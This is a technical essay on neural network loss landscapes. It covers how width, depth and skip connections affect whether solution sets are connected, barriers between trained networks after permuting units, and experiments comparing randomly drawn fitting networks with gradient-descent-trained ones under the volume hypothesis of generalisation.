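A linear network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and no biases multiplies its input by ab, where a is the incoming weight and b is the outgoing weight. If the target multiplier is 1, the solutions are the pairs with ab = 1, such as (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Any continuous path between these two pairs passes through a point where a = 0, which is not a solution because ab = 0 there. The solutions therefore form two separate pieces, one with both weights positive and one with both negative.

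A second hidden unit changes the condition to a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1 and opens a path. Suppose a₁ and b₁ start at 1 and the second unit's weights start at 0:

1. Raise a₂ from 0 to 1. The output stays the same because b₂ is 0.
2. Lower b₁ from 1 to 0 while raising b₂ from 0 to 1, keeping their sum at 1.
3. Move a₁ from 1 to −1. This has no effect because b₁ is now 0.
4. Lower b₁ from 0 to −1 and b₂ from 1 to 0 at the same rate, so that a₁b₁ rises as a₂b₂ falls.
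5. Return a₂ to 0.

The first unit's weights are now both −1, and the network has computed the same function throughout.

A change of variables shows that every solution belongs to the same piece. For each unit, let p = a + b and q = a − b, so that ab = (p² − q²)/4. With one unit, the condition is p² = 4 + q², and p must be either the positive or the negative root. With two units it is

p₁² + p₂² = 4 + q₁² + q₂²

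For any q₁ and q₂, the point (p₁, p₂) can be anywhere on a circle. A circle is connected and the q's can take any values, so the whole set is connected.

### Chains of weights

If a chain of L single weights has a product of 1, no weight can be zero and an even number of them must be negative. Half of the 2^L sign patterns meet this condition. Solutions with the same sign pattern are connected, but moving from one pattern to another would require a weight to pass through zero, so the solutions form 2^(L−1) separate pieces. A chain of two weights has two pieces and a chain of ten has 512.

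Chains of single units exaggerate the effect of depth. A sublevel set contains all configurations with a loss at or below a chosen level. In *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, Freeman and Bruna (2016) prove that every sublevel set of a linear network of any depth under squared loss is connected if each hidden layer is wider than the narrower of the input and output layers. With one input and one output, two units per hidden layer are enough. Adding a unit to each hidden layer of the ten-weight chain therefore joins its 512 pieces into one.

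Width does not change the number of pieces until it passes that threshold. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) show that when the input, output and hidden layers of a linear network all have the same width and the data have full rank, the solutions form 2^(L−1) pieces, whatever that width is. Every weight matrix must be invertible, so its determinant cannot cross zero, just as a single weight cannot in the chain. Swapping two units in a hidden layer reverses the signs of the determinants of the weight matrices on either side of it. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that, with at least two units per layer, a suitable reordering of the hidden units brings any two solutions into the same piece.

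Skip connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, also change the number of connected pieces. Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₃(w₂w₁ + 1), where the added 1 is the skip connection. For a target of 1, w₃ must equal 1/(w₂w₁ + 1), so each pair (w₁, w₂) gives exactly one solution unless w₁w₂ = −1. The excluded pairs form a curve with two branches, which divide the plane into three regions, so the solutions form three pieces. Without the skip connection, the excluded pairs are the two axes, so there are four pieces.

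### How a spare unit joins the copies

Nonlinear networks can also have separate copies of the same solution. Freeman and Bruna describe a network with two ReLU units, each of which handles one of two clusters of data. Swapping the units gives another solution, but on any path between the two solutions, the units' incoming weights must become parallel at some point. At that point the network cannot distinguish the clusters, and its error is at least ½.

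*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves that one spare unit per hidden layer is enough to connect the solutions. The proof assumes that the smallest network able to reach zero loss has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its units. If that network has one hidden layer of r units, its solutions are r! isolated points, one for each ordering. In a network with one more unit, the spare unit can copy another unit's incoming weights and gradually take over its outgoing weights without changing the network's function. The other unit then becomes the spare, and repeating this produces any order.

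If the smallest network that can represent a function has four units, it has 24 isolated solutions. Adding a fifth unit joins them into one connected set, which has 360 flat pieces according to Şimşek and colleagues' formula. In 120 of these pieces, one unit has no outgoing weight, and in the other 240, two units have the same incoming weights. Their theorem applies to smooth activations. ReLU networks have additional solutions because their units can be rescaled.

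### How much width is enough

If nothing is known about the smallest solution, the guarantees depend on the number of training examples, N. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) required 2N units in the first hidden layer. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) reduced this to N + 1. The theorem holds at any depth, as long as the later layers get steadily narrower and the activation is strictly monotonic and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU meets the activation requirements, but ordinary ReLU does not.

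As before, the extra unit ensures that at least one unit is redundant on the training data. On N training examples, a hidden unit's values form a list of N numbers, and at most N such lists can be linearly independent. With N + 1 units, at least one list is therefore a linear combination of the others. The other units' outgoing weights can be adjusted to replace that unit's contribution, so its own outgoing weights can be set to zero. Its incoming weights can then change without affecting the network's output. Repeating this step makes the first layers of two networks identical without changing the training loss, and an earlier theorem then gives a path between their remaining layers.

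Nguyen also proves that a network with one hidden layer of N units can have disconnected solutions. The proof uses N examples whose target outputs are linearly independent. At every solution, the N-by-N matrix of hidden values on these examples must then have a non-zero determinant. Swapping two hidden units reverses the determinant's sign, so any continuous path between the two arrangements must pass through a point where the determinant is zero, which cannot be a solution.

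This counterexample needs n linearly independent targets, which require at least n outputs, so for a classifier with ten outputs it covers only hidden layers of up to ten units. N + 1 is therefore the smallest width that works for all data, but a particular dataset may need far fewer units.

Freeman and Bruna show that, in an ordinary ReLU network with n inputs and one hidden layer of m units, any two configurations with a loss of at most λ are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds the larger of λ and ε, where ε shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/n). This works because some units in a wide layer have nearly the same incoming weights, so they can merge and leave others free. The guaranteed rate is very slow, though. Halving the bound takes 128 times as many units with seven inputs, and 2⁷⁸⁴ times as many with 784 inputs. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in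 Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) also proves that barriers decay in shallow ReLU networks, but does not claim that the connecting paths are straight.

Solutions found by training may be connected at smaller widths. Zhao and colleagues review proofs that a low-loss path joins two ReLU networks if both still perform well after some of their units are removed. Wider networks tend to tolerate this removal better. *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?* (2021) allows the weights of the remaining subnetworks to be optimised again, so the networks' layers can have far fewer units than there are training examples. Unlike Nguyen's theorem, its result covers only some solutions, chiefly those that gradient descent finds.

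### Barriers between trained networks

Mode connectivity means that a path of low loss joins two trained networks. If the straight line between their weights has low loss, they are linearly mode connected. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, define the barrier between configurations θ₁ and θ₂ as the largest value, for λ between 0 and 1, of

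loss(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − [λ loss(θ₁) + (1 − λ) loss(θ₂)]

For ab = 1 with squared error, the line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through (0, 0), so the barrier is 1. The line from (1, 1) to (100, 0.01) passes through (50.5, 0.505), where the product is 25.5 and the squared error is about 600. Yet these two solutions lie in the same piece, joined by a curved path of exact solutions. A high barrier on the straight line therefore does not show that two solutions are disconnected. Zhao and colleagues prove that such barriers can be arbitrarily high.

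Freeman and Bruna searched for bent paths by training a network between each pair of endpoints and repeating the step wherever the loss was still too high. They found paths for image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR10 and for a network that predicts the next word in a text. The search failed only on a counterexample they had built. Low-loss solutions were otherwise connected, but the paths between them became longer and needed more bends as the required loss fell.

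Requiring a straight path of low loss between two solutions is a stricter test of connectedness than allowing a curved one. Points on a straight path are weighted averages of the two networks' weights. Two training runs usually put similar units in different positions, so averaging mixes unrelated units. Entezari and colleagues measured the barrier, which is the rise in loss along the straight path, without first reordering the units to match. In shallow networks, the barrier rose with width and then fell, peaking at about the size needed to fit the training data. Adding layers of 1,024 units raised it quickly.

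Entezari and colleagues then searched for better orderings of the units. On MNIST, this removed the barrier for fully connected networks with one hidden layer at every width tested, and for those with two or four layers of 1,024 units. It did not significantly improve the results for deeper networks. Based on more than 3,000 trained networks, they conjecture that most solutions found by gradient descent in wide enough networks have no barriers between them once the units are reordered.

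A failed search does not disprove this, because there are so many orderings. A single layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10¹³, and three layers of 512 have about 10³⁴⁹⁸. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) searched more efficiently by matching units with similar weights or similar outputs. Networks of standard width still had barriers on CIFAR10, but widening the networks reduced the barriers to zero. On ImageNet, reordering reduced the barrier by 67%.

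Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022) matched the units of fully connected networks trained on pictures of clothing in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*. After matching, the barrier disappeared in wide networks but not in narrow ones, and it was higher in deeper networks. Most of their convolutional networks kept a clear barrier even when wide, and it grew when training used larger steps.

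Averaging itself causes some of the remaining barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) describes how the values inside an averaged network vary too little from one input to another. Rescaling these values reduced the barrier for a standard ResNet18 on CIFAR10 from 16% to 1.5%. A high barrier after reordering is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned different solutions.

### Wide networks that need no reordering

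Until recently, the usual explanation for the effect of width was that wider layers offer more orderings to choose from. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks do not need reordering at all. They averaged the weights of pairs of independently trained networks and measured how many percentage points of accuracy they lost:

| Network and data | Width (relative to standard) | Loss without reordering | Loss with reordering |
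|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, Fashion MNIST | 16 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR10 | 16 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR10 | 32 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The table shows that having many orderings to choose from is not the whole explanation. It does not establish that reordering is harmful, because each figure is an average over three pairs and some vary by several points.

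Ito and colleagues argue that each trained network uses only a few directions in its wide layers, and that two networks rarely use the same ones. When the two networks' weights are averaged, each network's half therefore processes only that network's signal. Averaging also halves the signal at every layer, so after L layers the output is the sum of the two networks' outputs divided by 2^L. The averaged network predicts the same class as an ensemble of the two, but its scores are much smaller, by a factor of about a million in a plain network with 20 layers. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores before measuring the loss barrier, which then fell almost to zero. When they weakened weight decay, the networks used more directions and the effect disappeared.

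Zhan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, study ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from a smaller network. Even after reordering the neurons, the barrier falls, rises and falls again as the network gets wider, a pattern called double descent. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that removing the barrier between two networks is easier than finding orderings that remove all the barriers in a larger group. Among three networks, the barriers fell as the networks got wider. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports that, after reordering, straight low-loss paths connect networks that send each input to a few specialised subnetworks.

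None of these experiments compares wide and deep networks with the same number of weights. Making a network 32 times as wide gives it roughly a thousand times as many weights, and Entezari and colleagues added layers without making the existing ones narrower.

### Connected sets can be small

Connecting the solutions need not increase their volume much. Suppose every weight is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the target multiplier is 0.25 with a tolerance of 0.01. With one hidden unit, the solutions form two pieces with a total volume of 0.0139. With two hidden units, they form one piece with a volume of 0.0142.

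A connected set can also be extremely thin. If the five-unit network described earlier has seven inputs, one output and no biases, it has 40 weights, but the flat pieces that make up its solution set have at most seven dimensions. Suppose the weights can be off by up to δ in each of the other 33 directions. The volume around such a piece is proportional to δ³³, so halving δ divides it by about 8.6 billion. In the four-unit network, the volume around each isolated solution is proportional to δ³². Adding the fifth unit therefore connects the solutions, but the volume around them shrinks faster as δ falls.

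The solutions can also split into more pieces as depth grows while their total volume stays the same. A chain of weights that classifies numbers as positive or negative is correct whenever the product of its weights is positive. Under any symmetric continuous prior, the correct configurations have a volume of ½ at every depth, but they form a single piece with one weight and 512 separate pieces with ten.

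### Reaching a solution in small steps

Guess and check draws each configuration independently, so its estimates don't depend on whether the solutions are connected. A sampler that takes small random steps among the fitting configurations can get stuck in one connected piece of the set. It still samples every function in the right proportions if all the pieces are copies of each other with neurons reordered or signs flipped. But if some pieces contain different functions, its estimate of the share of fitting configurations that generalise can be badly wrong.

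For gradient descent, the most useful guarantee is that the sublevel sets are connected at every loss level. This rules out bad valleys, which are regions from which the loss must rise before it can reach its minimum. Disconnected sublevel sets can also be free of bad valleys. In the ab = 1 example, both pieces have zero loss, so training needs to reach only one of them. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* proves that a hidden layer of N units is enough to rule out bad valleys, although the best solutions may still lie in several separate valleys.

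Connected solutions can still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained five-unit networks on data from a four-unit network, starting from 50 random configurations. The solutions form a single connected set, but only some of the runs reached it. When the trained networks had 45 units, all the runs reached a solution.

They trace the difference to saddles, where the slope is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Saddles arise, for example, when two units duplicate each other and the network behaves like a smaller one. Suppose the smallest solution needs 100 units and the network has 101. Each best configuration of a 99-unit network produces about 25 times as many flat sets of saddles as there are flat sets of solutions. With three such hidden layers, the ratio is about 25³, or 15,625. If each layer has many spare units, the ratio is below one. Adding layers therefore raises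 the ratio in narrow networks and lowers it in very wide ones. These ratios compare the number of sets, not their volumes, so they do not give the probability that training gets stuck.

The results of barrier experiments also depend on how the researchers found the solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues construct solutions for a small network that no reordering of neurons can join by a straight low-loss path. They also failed to find such paths between networks early in training. They conclude that linear connectivity comes from the training method, not from the architecture alone. Entezari and colleagues note that there are many other solutions, which generalise differently from one another, and that gradient descent never reaches most of them. A low barrier between two trained networks is therefore weak evidence about a typical configuration drawn by guess and check.

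### Equal training loss, different predictions

A path of zero training loss can lead from a good solution to a very bad one. The earlier linear network, with one weight for each of its two inputs, has a single training example, (1, 1), with a target of 0.5. Every pair of weights that adds up to 0.5 fits, and these pairs form a straight line with no barrier between them. If the true function ignores the second input, the correct pair is (0.5, 0). On the new input (1, −1), this pair predicts 0.5, but (0, 0.5) predicts −0.5 and (−100, 100.5) predicts −200.5.

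Nguyen's theorem has the same consequence for nonlinear networks. A wide enough network can fit both the training data and a test set in which every label is wrong. If the network also meets the theorem's conditions, a path connects the weights that do this to weights that get the test set right, and the training loss along the path never exceeds the higher of the losses at its two ends. Freeman and Bruna acknowledge that their theory does not address the difference between training loss and true risk.

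In the experiments that Zhao and colleagues review, paths between networks trained in the usual way often keep the test loss nearly constant as well. These networks already generalise about equally well, so the paths link good solutions to other good ones. The networks at each end may still work differently. Zhao and colleagues also cite studies in which networks with no straight low-loss path between them relied on different features of the data. Some of these were language models that generalised in different ways.

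## What happens when weights are drawn at random until they fit

Several groups have used guess and check, or faster ways of estimating the same volumes, to compare networks of different widths and depths. Their results conflict, and most don't match the matrix sensing theorems.

### The first comparison with gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues wanted to know whether networks need gradient descent to generalise. The slides for their talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, describe the experiment. They used LeNet, a small convolutional image classifier, with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR10 photographs, using between 2 and 32 training images. They repeatedly drew every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1 until the network classified all the training images correctly.

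The random networks were much more accurate on the test images than linear models and about as accurate as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, and wider ones did better. Fitting the training images did not guarantee this, because a network of this size can fit them and still get all 10,000 test images wrong. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the volume of good solutions is enough to explain generalisation when training data are scarce.

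However, Chiang and colleagues compared random and trained networks only within bins of similar normalised loss. They divided each layer's weights by their overall size before computing this loss, because once a ReLU classifier is right on every training image, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any of its answers. According to the slides, gradient descent would have done much better without the bins, because most random draws have a high normalised loss. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical random network is as accurate as a typical trained one.

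For larger training sets, two other gradient-free searches replaced guess and check. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other tries random changes close to the best solution so far. The networks they found generalised about as well as those trained with gradient descent. But these searches don't sample configurations in proportion to their volume, so, as noted in the slides, the results don't directly support the volume hypothesis.

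### Starting weights and normalised losses

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. For each method, they collected 2,000 LeNet networks that fitted these images and tested them on all 2,008 test images of the two digits. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guess and check. When they started gradient descent from weights of the standard size, its accuracy rose to 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check, which does not depend on the scale of ReLU layers, stayed about the same.

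Large starting weights make gradient descent stop too early. A ReLU layer with 120 inputs and weights between −1 and 1 makes a typical signal about 4.5 times larger, so after several layers the network's scores are huge. As soon as the right class has the highest score on every training image, it usually leads by a wide margin. At a lead of 20, the slope of the loss is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the weights barely move after that. The trained networks that Chiang and colleagues compared with random ones had therefore stopped improving almost as soon as they fitted the data.

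Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from 500 configurations found by guess and check. These already fitted the training images, but further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. Configurations this accurate must therefore be uncommon among those that fit, even though gradient descent reaches them easily.

The claim that guess and check improves with width depended on how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss. They divided the network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). For a square Gaussian layer under standard scaling, this norm is about 10 at width 100 and 20 at width 400, but the most the layer can stretch an input stays close to 2. A wide random network therefore tends to have a higher normalised loss than a narrow one that separates the images equally well. Comparing the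 two at the same normalised loss selects wide networks that separate the images unusually well.

Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how quickly the output can change as the image changes, so that the loss reflects the distance between the images and the decision boundary, where the network's answer switches. With this normalisation, random networks in a fixed bin became less accurate as width increased, the opposite result. They therefore based their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all fitting networks, which requires no normalisation.

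### Wider and deeper image classifiers

To measure the effect of shape, Peleg and Hein drew random weights until they had 100 networks that fit the training set, for each shape and each training set size. They repeated this with four sets of images. Most of the training sets had at most 32 digits or 24 CIFAR10 photographs.

The width experiment used five-layer LeNets, with 269 to 43,746 weights and biases for MNIST. The probability of fitting the training images was the same at every width. The average test accuracy of the random networks did not change either, except for a slight rise on CIFAR10 among the narrowest ones. The spread of accuracies also looked the same at the smallest and largest widths, so the result holds whatever accuracy a network must reach to count as good. Networks trained by gradient descent, however, clearly improved with width.

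The depth experiments used a five-layer LeNet with 4,753 weights and biases, and smaller versions made by repeatedly removing the largest layer, down to two layers with 198 weights and biases. With randomly drawn weights, the deeper networks fitted the training images less often, and those that fitted were less accurate on new images. Gradient descent also did worse with depth on harder tasks, such as telling 3 from 5, but extra layers did little harm when telling 0 from 7. Random draws gave a similar pattern in fully connected networks and small residual networks.

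This experiment measures the effect of width and depth on volume more directly than any other. The number of guesses needed to find a fit gives V(fitting), and testing the accepted networks gives the share of that volume that generalises. Multiplying the two gives the volume of good configurations. Widening the network changed neither quantity, so the volume of good configurations stayed the same. Adding layers reduced both, so good configurations became rarer both in the whole weight space and among the configurations that fit.

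The MNIST results also allow a rough comparison of shallow and deep networks at equal size, which Peleg and Hein do not make. The narrowest five-layer network, with 269 weights and biases, does about as well under guess and check as the five-layer network with 4,753. The two-layer network has only 198, but it fits more often and generalises better than the larger five-layer network, so it should also beat the narrowest one. At around 200 weights, the shallow network therefore seems to have the larger volume of good configurations, at least for this architecture and these digits.

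It is less clear why the deeper networks fit less often. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions, but very simple functions could also make fitting rarer. A network that gives every image the same answer cannot fit two classes. If extra layers raised the share of such networks from 50% to 95% and changed nothing else, the probability of fitting would fall to a tenth of its previous value, but the networks that did fit would be as accurate as before. The drop in accuracy therefore needs a further explanation, such as a change in which functions the remaining networks compute.

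The main limitation is that the training sets are small, though Peleg and Hein found the same trends with 128 images of 0 and 7. Guessing labels at random would take about 3 × 10³⁸ tries to fit that many images, so random networks must match these labels far more often than chance. But 0 and 7 are easy to tell apart, and guess and check is still far too slow for harder pairs, more classes or ordinary amounts of data.

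### Estimating volumes too small to hit

With ten classes, a random function fits 30 images with probability 10⁻³⁰ and 600 images with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Wang-Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics for counting the states of a system at each energy, can compare volumes this small. Pakman and colleagues applied it to networks in which every weight is either −1 or 1, so the volume of a set is proportional to the number of configurations in it.

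The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of configurations with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. The method takes a random walk through the configurations and adjusts its estimates along the way:

1. Set g to 1 for every pair of accuracies, set all visit counts to zero, and set a factor f to about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, usually between three and nine, and measure the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the resulting network.
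3. Move to the new configuration with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay put.
4. Multiply g by f at the pair of accuracies where the walk now is, and add one to that pair's visit count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until all the pairs have similar visit counts, for example until the lowest count is more than 80% of the average. Then reset the counts and replace f with its square root.
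6. Stop when the logarithm of f has fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷, which takes 17 of these reductions.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 configurations, of which 999 have a test accuracy of 60% and one has 90%. If each step proposes one of the 1,000 at random and the walk always accepts, it spends 0.1% of its time at 90%. If g is instead set to 999 for the first accuracy and 1 for the second, the walk always accepts a move to the 90% configuration but accepts only one in 999 proposed moves away from it, so it spends half its time at each accuracy. Equal visit counts therefore show that the estimates of g are in the right proportions.

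The walk uses the test images to count the configurations at every test accuracy. The final estimate does not favour configurations with high accuracy, so this does not amount to training on the test images.

Pakman and colleagues split the range of accuracies into overlapping windows, ran a separate walk in each, and let neighbouring walks swap configurations. They covered only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies in a range about ten percentage points wide around the peak. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

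The method gives only the ratios between values of g. It can therefore show how accurate most of the configurations that fit the data are, but not how much of the weight space they fill. Unlike guess and check, the method cannot show whether a wide or a deep network fits the data more often.

### Spirals and molecular dynamics

Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, had already used Wang-Landau sampling on a small network with continuous weights. The task was to separate two interlocking spirals in a plane, given 20 points from each. Zhang drew the weights and biases uniformly between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the width, so their variance shrank with width as it does under standard scaling.

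Zhang compared random and trained networks with the same training loss. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units, and between 116 and 258 weights and biases. In all eight comparisons, the random networks had higher test accuracy, by 9 to 12 percentage points. For example, the largest network reached 78% after the longer of two training runs, while random configurations with the same loss averaged 87%.

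Zhang then looked at all the configurations that classified the 40 training points correctly. Their typical test accuracy rose as the network got deeper and fell as it got wider, as in matrix sensing. Zhang found the effect of width counter-intuitive and left its cause as an open question.

These trends are harder to see when the networks have the same training loss instead of the same training accuracy. At a loss of about 0.08, random networks with three layers averaged 85% at both widths. At a loss between 0.01 and 0.02, three layers of eight units averaged 87% and four layers of six units averaged 85%, although the second network should have done better according to both trends. These averages come from only six pairs of training and test sets, so small differences may be due to chance.

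*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies larger networks by combining the Wang-Landau approach with molecular dynamics, which physicists use to simulate moving particles. Each weight acts like the position of a particle, and the slope of the loss acts like a force on it. The simulation reaches regions of low loss much faster than random changes do. The Wang-Landau part corrects for the time the simulation spends in those regions, so the result is still an estimate of volume.

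One study estimated the volumes of weight space occupied by different configurations for four machine learning tasks. At low training loss, most of the volume generally belonged to configurations that generalised at least as well as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. The study calls this the high-entropy advantage, because entropy is the physicists' term for the logarithm of such a volume.

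According to the 2026 journal version of the paper, random configurations have a larger advantage over trained ones in narrower networks. Pakman and colleagues note that it disappears in one of the examples once the network is wide enough. The advantage could shrink without random configurations getting worse. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, trained networks improved with width while random ones stayed the same.

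### Thirty, 300 and 600 images

Networks trained by gradient descent had generalised better than random configurations in the guess-and-check experiments, but worse in the molecular dynamics experiments. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the difference, so they tested three sizes of training set. The networks had to sort MNIST digits or Fashion MNIST pictures of clothing into all ten classes.

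The base network has one convolutional layer, a fully connected hidden layer of 64 units and an output layer. The wider version has 128 hidden units, which doubles the total number of weights. The deeper version adds a small second convolutional layer. In each cell of the table, the first percentage is the most common test accuracy among randomly drawn weight configurations that fit the training data, and the second is the average accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent.

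| Training images | Base | Deeper | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 | 29.5 / 55.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 68.7 / 84.1 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 | 72.9 / 85.5 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 | 32.4 / 53.6 | 33.4 / 61.2 |
| Fashion MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 62.0 / 77.5 |
| Fashion MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 | 65.6 / 71.0 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

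Gradient descent did better every time, but its lead generally shrank as the training set grew. For the base network on MNIST, the lead fell from 30.2 points to 16.6 and then 13.5. The exception was the deeper network on MNIST, where the lead rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600.

On MNIST, the trained network's lead grows if we compare the ratio of errors instead. The random base network made 1.7 times as many test errors as the trained one with 30 training images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So at least on MNIST, the lead in accuracy shrinks partly because both methods make fewer errors.

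As the training set grew, the accuracies of the fitting configurations also clustered more tightly around the most common value. With 600 MNIST images, nearly all the fitting configurations of the base network had an accuracy close to 75%, so those that match the 88.5% reached by gradient descent must be a negligible share. Whether the volume hypothesis holds here depends on whether 75% counts as generalising well.

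Width improved the random networks in five of the six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, and made almost no difference in the sixth. Depth helped slightly with 30 images, gave mixed results with 300 and made the networks about two points worse with 600. Up to 600 images, this trend is the opposite of what Peleg and Hein had speculated, which was that deeper networks would do better under guess and check if they had enough data.

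These effects of shape are small, and Pakman and colleagues show repeated estimates for only one of the settings. They attribute the differences from Peleg and Hein's results to the particular networks and datasets. The comparison also provides little evidence about which shape makes better use of its weights, because widening the network added over 200 times as many weights as deepening it.

The amount of data cannot fully explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Zhang's random networks beat trained ones with only 40 training points, and one of the training sets used by Yang and colleagues was just as small. The difficulty of the task probably matters more than the number of examples. Forty points are enough to trace much of two spirals in a plane, whereas 30 images spread over ten classes give only three examples of each.

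Weak training may also explain part of the result on spirals. Narrow networks are often hard to train, and Zhang's gained two to four points when trained for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 2,000. Longer training, or a better method, might have closed more of the gap. Pakman and colleagues trained their networks in an unusual way, because gradient descent cannot gradually change a weight from −1 to 1. Their method adjusts continuous weights and rounds them to −1 or 1 when the network makes predictions.

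### Comparison with the matrix theorems

Only the spiral experiment matches the theorems of Alexander and colleagues on both width and depth:

| Task | Training examples | Effect of width on random draws | Effect of depth on random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a rank-one 5 × 5 matrix | 15 measurements | Worse | Better |
| Separating two spirals | 40 points | Worse | Better |
| Separating two classes of images | Mostly up to 32 | Almost none | Worse |
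| Separating ten classes of images | 30 to 600 | Slightly better | Mixed |

The width results are easier to reconcile. In the infinite-width limit for matrix sensing, the network's kernel carries no information about the unmeasured part of the matrix. On images, the kernel leads to similar outputs for similar pictures, which often belong to the same class. Even an infinitely wide random network that fits the training images can therefore do much better than chance on new ones.

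The same limit explains why the probability of fitting did not change with width. Once the network's outputs on the training images nearly follow their limiting distribution, adding width barely changes the probability of each way of labelling those images. The theorem is therefore compatible with Peleg and Hein's result, although it is surprising that the probability was already steady in a network with 269 weights and biases.

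The results on depth are harder to explain, because the experiments differ in several ways at once, including the target. The matrix sensing target has rank one, which depth favours, but there is no similar reason to expect depth to favour the boundary between two kinds of image. The spiral boundary doesn't look simple in this sense either, since a network needs many bends to follow it. Depth may help there because a few layers of six units can barely represent the spiral, a reason unrelated to low rank.

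The image experiments also drew weights from a uniform or binary prior, while the depth theorem assumes a Gaussian one. They used ordinary ReLU units, which Alexander and colleagues could not test.

The image networks may also have been too wide for depth to have the effect the theorem describes, because the collapse towards rank one depends on the ratio of depth to width. Alexander and colleagues used up to ten layers of five units, a ratio of 2. The ratio was around one half for the spiral networks. In Peleg and Hein's deepest LeNet, the fully connected hidden layers had 40 and 28 units, so the ratio was below 0.2. It was about 0.06 in the deeper network used by Pakman and colleagues. Depth helped in the two tasks with the highest ratios. This fits the theory, but four experiments that differ in so many other ways cannot confirm it.

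The amount of information in the training data could also reverse the effect of depth. In matrix sensing, the measurements are enough to identify the target, so a network that strongly favours rank one is likely to find it. Sixteen images are consistent with many boundaries, including many simple ones, so a stronger preference for simplicity could favour the wrong one. If this were the main reason, depth should help more as the training set grows. But in the ten-class experiments it helped less as the set grew, although those experiments tested only one extra layer.

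Finally, "adding depth" means different things in these experiments. An extra linear layer of the same width adds weights without changing which matrices the network can compute, so it affects only the volume of weight configurations that produce each matrix. Going from two layers to five in Peleg and Hein's experiment multiplies the number of weights and biases by 24 and also changes which functions the network can compute. The loss of accuracy could come from either change. Adding linear layers to an image classifier, as Huh and colleagues did with gradient descent, would separate the two, but none of these experiments with random weights included this test.

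## Whether trained networks follow the volumes

Guess and check finds functions in proportion to their volume, but networks used in practice are trained by gradient descent. Volumes can explain generalisation in trained networks only if gradient descent does roughly the same. It did in one large experiment on handwritten digits, but in several other settings it regularly reached solutions that random draws almost never find.

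### Volumes and basins of attraction

A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training leads to that function. The basin can be much larger or smaller than the set of weights that compute the function. Suppose a network has a single weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. A narrow set of solutions lies between 2 and 2.1, a broad set lies between 6 and 8, and the loss has a peak at 5. Guess and check lands in the broad set about 95% of the time, because that set has 20 times the volume. Gradient descent moves downhill from either side of the peak, so it reaches each set half the time.

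Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, split the odds into two factors. For two sets A and B of configurations that fit the training data,

P(A)/P(B) = V(A)/V(B) × D(A)/D(B)

Here P is the probability that training ends in a set and V is the set's volume. The density D is P divided by V, so it measures how strongly training favours the set relative to its volume. If A is the narrow set in the example, the volume ratio is 1/20 and the density ratio is 20. Scherlis and Belrose doubt that the density ratio is exactly 1 in real networks. They propose a weaker volume hypothesis, in which the volume ratio affects the odds more than the density ratio does.

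Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, give a reason to expect trained networks to follow the volumes. If volumes differ by hundreds of orders of magnitude, the sizes of the basins of attraction probably follow them, at least roughly. The paper compares this to RNA evolution, which tends to find the shapes that random sequences produce most often, because it comes across them first.

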